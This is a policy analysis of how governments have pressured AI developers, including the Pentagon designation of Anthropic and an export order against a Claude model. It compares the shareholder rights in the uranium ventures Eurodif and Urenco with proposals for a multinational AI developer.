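The government has a serious argument for the exclusion. An army that relies on a model during an operation needs to know that it will work, because people could die if the supplier objects at that point. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this risk by ending the contract and buying another model. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Hegseth's public break with Anthropic. Hegseth also barred contractors from using Claude in their defence work, so Anthropic lost much more than one contract by refusing.

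Even so, Anthropic has not publicly given up either limit. The contract's full value of $200 million equals 1.25% of the company's $16 billion in sales in the first half of 2026. Its executives have said the designation could cost billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). But investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, while the designation was in force. The Pentagon had little leverage over Anthropic's rules because other customers were buying so much, although it did have leverage over its own contractors.

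### What a government can withhold

These powers worked best when a developer could not replace what the government could take away. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's money, but it could not move its company, staff and data centres out of American jurisdiction on the evening of June 12, or sell Fable 5 abroad without the licence that the Commerce Department demanded. xAI could lose Malaysian users more easily than American ones, but blocks in several countries and an investigation in Britain were harder to ignore.

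The government can also act faster than the courts. The letter stopped Fable 5 within hours, while Anthropic waited more than six months for a ruling on the designation in Washington. A model can lose much of its commercial value in that time, so a developer that expects to win in court may still settle. The government had no shares in Anthropic to lose money on during the 18 days offline. Those days were costly for Anthropic, and critics argued that they helped Chinese developers catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

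Governments can also use these powers to punish a developer for being careful. Between February and June, one administration penalised Anthropic first for keeping safety limits that the military disliked, and then for having safeguards that the administration considered too weak. These positions are compatible, because the limits covered the military's use of Claude and the safeguards covered the public's. But other developers may conclude that they are safer if they stay on good terms with the administration, whatever their tests show. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

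Anthropic wrote on the day it withdrew Fable 5 that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A law creating that process could name the tests in advance, require written reasons and let a developer appeal quickly. It could also bar officials from using the power against a company merely for refusing a contract. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

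## Uranium enrichment joint ventures and proposals for a multinational AI developer

The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 also cut off customers in allied countries, whose governments had no say in it. Those governments could avoid such dependence by owning a frontier developer together. None has done so yet, but states have jointly owned companies that enrich uranium, another dangerous technology. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope uranium-235, slightly for reactor fuel and much more for a bomb. Two European ventures from the 1970s, Eurodif and Urenco, gave their state shareholders very different rights.

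### Iran's share in Eurodif

France led the Eurodif consortium, which built an enrichment plant in the south of the country. In the mid-1970s the shah's government in Iran lent $1 billion to build the plant, and received a stake and the right to buy 10% of the output.

Iran held its stake in Eurodif through Sofidif, a joint company owned 40% by Iran and 60% by France. Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif, according to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, so Iran's indirect share was 10%. France had the majority in Sofidif, so Iran could not direct Sofidif's votes on its own unless the two had agreed on special rules, although some accounts describe Iran's indirect share as a blocking minority. Iran was also due to own 20% of a second consortium, Coredif, whose plant was never built.

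After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government repudiated its nuclear agreements with France. According to the summary of *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1982), Eurodif and Sofidif sued for damages and sought to freeze the loan repayments that France owed Iran. The loan had helped Iran secure a supply of uranium, but once the dispute began, Iran's opponents could try to withhold the large sum it was owed.

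Iran later decided it wanted the uranium after all. In July 1991 its foreign minister was in Paris to complete a financial settlement. He asked for enriched uranium at the last moment, and the French minister did not sign, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The two countries settled at the end of the year. Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest, and French firms were compensated for their losses, according to the Arms Control Association. France still refused to deliver uranium, arguing that the contract had expired in 1990.

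Iran remained a shareholder, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran had claimed a contractual right and tried to use it, but got only its money back. This was partly because the plant was in France, but Iran had also repudiated the agreements itself and was under Western sanctions by 1991. Even with a perfect contract, though, Iran would have needed France to let the uranium leave the country, just as a developer with a data centre abroad needs the host state's cooperation.

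### Urenco's committee of governments

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 and founded Urenco the next year to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. The treaty entitles each country, or companies it names, to an equal share. The British and Dutch governments now own a third each, and two German energy companies, E.ON and RWE, own the rest. The German government owns no shares, but it has the same veto as the other two governments because the veto comes from the treaty.

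The text, in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), sets up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. All its decisions must be unanimous. They include:

- transfers of the technology outside the three countries, and licences to use it there
- exports of equipment and enriched uranium
- safeguards against military use, and questions about secrecy and security procedures
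- changes to the make-up of the joint companies
- the sites of major plants

The committee can also give the companies binding orders. A profitable export therefore cannot go ahead if one government refuses, even if Urenco's managers and the other two governments want it. If an export would earn Urenco €30 million, for example, refusing it would cost the British and Dutch governments €10 million each as owners, while the German government would lose only some tax revenue.

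Urenco's governments also have a better claim to the enriched uranium than Iran had. The companies must try to fill every order from customers in the three countries, and must fill it if the customer's country covers any missing finance. A government can take a dispute to arbitration unless another objects on security grounds. The treaty let governments withdraw after ten years with a year's notice, but required arrangements to keep the duties on weapons and secrecy in force.

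| | Iran in Eurodif | Each government in Urenco |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | About 10%, indirectly | A third, held by companies in Germany's case |
| Plants | In France | At first in two of the three countries, later in all three |
| Control over exports | None | Veto |
| Claim to enriched uranium | Purchase contract | Treaty duty to serve customers in its territory |
| If its partners refuse | Could claim money | Can seek arbitration or withhold consent to their plans |

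In the best-known dispute among the governments, Dutch politicians in the late 1970s held up a contract to supply Brazil with reactor fuel because they wanted stricter controls on the plutonium that the reactors would produce. Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead, and the Dutch eventually accepted a compromise. The veto gave the Dutch time to negotiate over safeguards but did not stop the sale.

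Urenco's expansion abroad has required further agreements between governments. According to the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear research centre, the three countries signed one with the United States in 1992 that covers Urenco's plant in New Mexico. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2005), contains another with France, for a centrifuge venture between Urenco and Areva. Operators in the United States and France can run the centrifuges without access to their designs, much as customers can use an AI model without access to its weights.

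### A theft and a failed sale

The committee could veto only transfers submitted for its approval, so its veto did not protect against theft. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for an Amsterdam laboratory subcontracted to Urenco's Dutch partner. He translated secret centrifuge documents and visited the plant at Almelo. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with stolen centrifuge designs, which became the basis of a nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's earlier shares in Eurodif had given it no enrichment technology, and it obtained that technology through the theft from Urenco.

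The three governments had the formal power to set strict security procedures, but they relied on a subcontractor in one country to keep its staff away from secrets they did not need. Joint ownership can make secrets harder to protect because each new member may bring more sites, suppliers and people with access. Requiring unanimity can also delay stricter rules, since a government that finds them too expensive can block them as easily as it can block an export.

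The owners' commercial interests later strained the arrangement. Germany decided in 2011 to give up nuclear power, so E.ON and RWE had little reason to keep their shares. In 2013 the British government announced that it wanted to sell its one-third share, while the Dutch government wanted safeguards for the technology before any sale. The owners never completed a sale, although Laka Foundation's *URENCO 1970‒2020* described a market with too much capacity and a shrinking order book. Because the committee controlled the make-up of the companies, an owner who wanted to leave could not simply accept the highest bid.

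### Three plans for a multinational AI developer

The most detailed AI proposal is modelled on Intelsat, another venture from the period, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, reports that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

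The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone, but it chose to share it with other countries because it wanted influence in developing countries during the Cold War and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969. Permanent agreements later capped the American share of the vote at 40%.

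Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Two other plans would leave the United States out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with computing capacity and researchers but not enough to compete alone. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after Fable 5 went offline, describes what a serious attempt by such countries would take.

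| | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, with others able to buy in | Bridge powers, with no fixed list | EU, Canada and Australia, with others welcome later |
| Voting rule | By ownership, with 52% for the US | None specified | None specified, but outside funders would not get full votes |
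| Release | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Founding members choose how to share models | No rule, but envoys would tell the company each government's limits |
| Security | Encrypted weights divided among founders, plus kill switches | A few core sites, with little reliance on foreign compute | Protection by members' security agencies |
| Main reason to join | For the US, lower costs, more talent, secure chip supplies and continued dominance | Less dependence on the US and China | A frontier model that Washington cannot switch off |

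Under Forethought's plan, the eight founders other than the United States would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds threshold alone.

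American power would then be limited mainly by the requirement that six of the nine founders consent. To release a model, the United States would need five of its eight allied co-founders to agree, so any four of them could block it. But the draft treaty at the end of the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes, not the founders' consent. A treaty negotiated from that draft could accidentally remove the allies' veto.

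The draft's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model and when to publish its weights, but not when to start a training run or how the project's own staff use a model. The United States could therefore probably decide those two matters with its simple majority, subject to any safety policy the members had adopted by two-thirds of the votes. The hypothetical golden share in an AI developer also did not cover training runs or internal use.

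Forethought's plan would also require six founders to cooperate to decrypt the model's weights, if this proves technically possible. This would protect a stored copy, but the weights normally have to be decrypted on the chips that run the model, and half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States. If the American government seized a running data centre, the other founders could use their kill switches, provided these still worked.

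Forethought thinks the United States might accept such limits because it would keep control of most decisions and get a temporary monopoly. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside the project unless the project approved. Countries that make essential chip-making equipment could also threaten to withhold it if the United States refused. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today but expects governments to take greater risks if they believe a rival is close to AGI. It describes its support for an international project as tentative.

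### Building a developer without the United States

The projects that Abecassis and colleagues and Leicht propose do not require the United States to join, but they would still need American chips. Their members would be partly in Iran's position, because they could invest heavily and then have another state refuse them an essential supply. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that reducing it would require investing in the members' own chip industries.

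Leicht expects the American government to try to stop the project or lure members away. He proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the chip-making machines and materials that American companies need. The threat is partly aimed at Nvidia, which would have a reason to lobby the White House to keep exports open. He calls this a highly risky bet. To discourage members from leaving, he would make any country that withdrew early lose its initial investment. An unhappy minority might then stay in the project without being able to change its safety policy.

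The plans also differ greatly in cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the largest computing cluster about $21 billion. Leicht estimates $500 billion over four years for the whole enterprise, including roughly $275–300 billion for some 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. A developer needs many experiments as well as the final training run, and Leicht also includes staff, acquisitions and $80 billion to keep voters' support.

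Even Leicht's budget averages only $125 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and argues that no coalition of middle powers could match them. Leicht replies that a project without billions of customers needs less compute than those companies. Abecassis and colleagues hope to save more by trying new methods and concentrating on reliability. Leicht considers new methods too uncertain to justify the whole investment, but he also doubts that governments will ever approve his own plan.

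These two plans focus more on reaching the frontier than on stopping a dangerous release. Abecassis and colleagues want responsible development to attract researchers, but they let founding members choose between licensing models, serving them centrally and publishing them openly. They also argue that members' differing interests would make it hard to withhold the technology from everyone. That would reassure a country worried about losing access, but it is a drawback if the members need to withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Urenco's rules, by contrast, disagreement between governments stops an export.

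### Counting centrifuges and copying weights

Urenco's veto works partly because enrichment can be physically tracked. A plant takes years to build, inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, and exports have to cross a border. Pakistan needed factories, parts and years of work to use the designs Khan had stolen, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

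In the discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader argued that a multinational project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading. To address the related problem of military secrets, Forethought's report proposes giving full access to a small group of founders and less access to a larger group. It suggests the Five Eyes, five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence. Limiting access this way would reduce the number of places from which weights could leak. But Khan needed access in only one country, and Forethought acknowledges that more participants could make security harder than in a purely American project.

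Compute is a better match for centrifuges because data centres need buildings, power and large numbers of chips. Forethought would therefore limit training by the number of operations. But better algorithms can produce the same model with fewer operations. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that once took 10<sup>27</sup>, and so stay below the original limit. The draft treaty therefore lets the project revise the limit, but the project would have to notice such improvements in time.

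The other main difference is that private developers already lead in AI, whereas governments built much of the early satellite technology and controlled the rockets. Forethought replies that governments may become more involved as AI's cost, military importance and risks grow. The project it proposes would also hire existing developers instead of competing with them, as Intelsat hired companies to build its satellites. AT&T planned its own satellite network before the American government chose a shared one, so a strong private company need not rule out a public project. But AT&T depended on the government for launches, while today's AI developers already own or rent most of the computing capacity they need.

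Private developers also make it harder to copy Urenco's restrictions. The three governments promised not to exploit centrifuges commercially outside their joint companies, so a refusal by the committee covered everything they did with the technology. The members of a multinational AI developer could veto only that developer's releases, not those of rivals such as OpenAI. Forethought's plan deals with this by banning large training runs outside the project. The other two plans have no comparable restriction on American or Chinese developers.

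### Europe's joint laboratory

On December 2, 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a much smaller project called the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory whose shareholder will be a consortium of states (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*). The laboratory is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

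The founders say the laboratory will start with more than €1 billion in resources, including computing time and engineering help. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million of this over five years. The states are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running all year, or 0.4% of the 3 million in Leicht's plan. The laboratory is therefore unlikely to train a frontier model soon, and its planned research on simulation and models of the physical world may not require one.

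The laboratory will choose its own projects and divide the computing time between them. Its founders want open science but also expect to create companies from some of the results. They have not yet decided how to license its models or their weights, Libnanews reported. The states could still agree which test results would mean that a model needs their consent before publication, and whether one government's refusal could block it. They would find this easier to agree on before the laboratory has a valuable model, when refusing would not yet mean giving up revenue.
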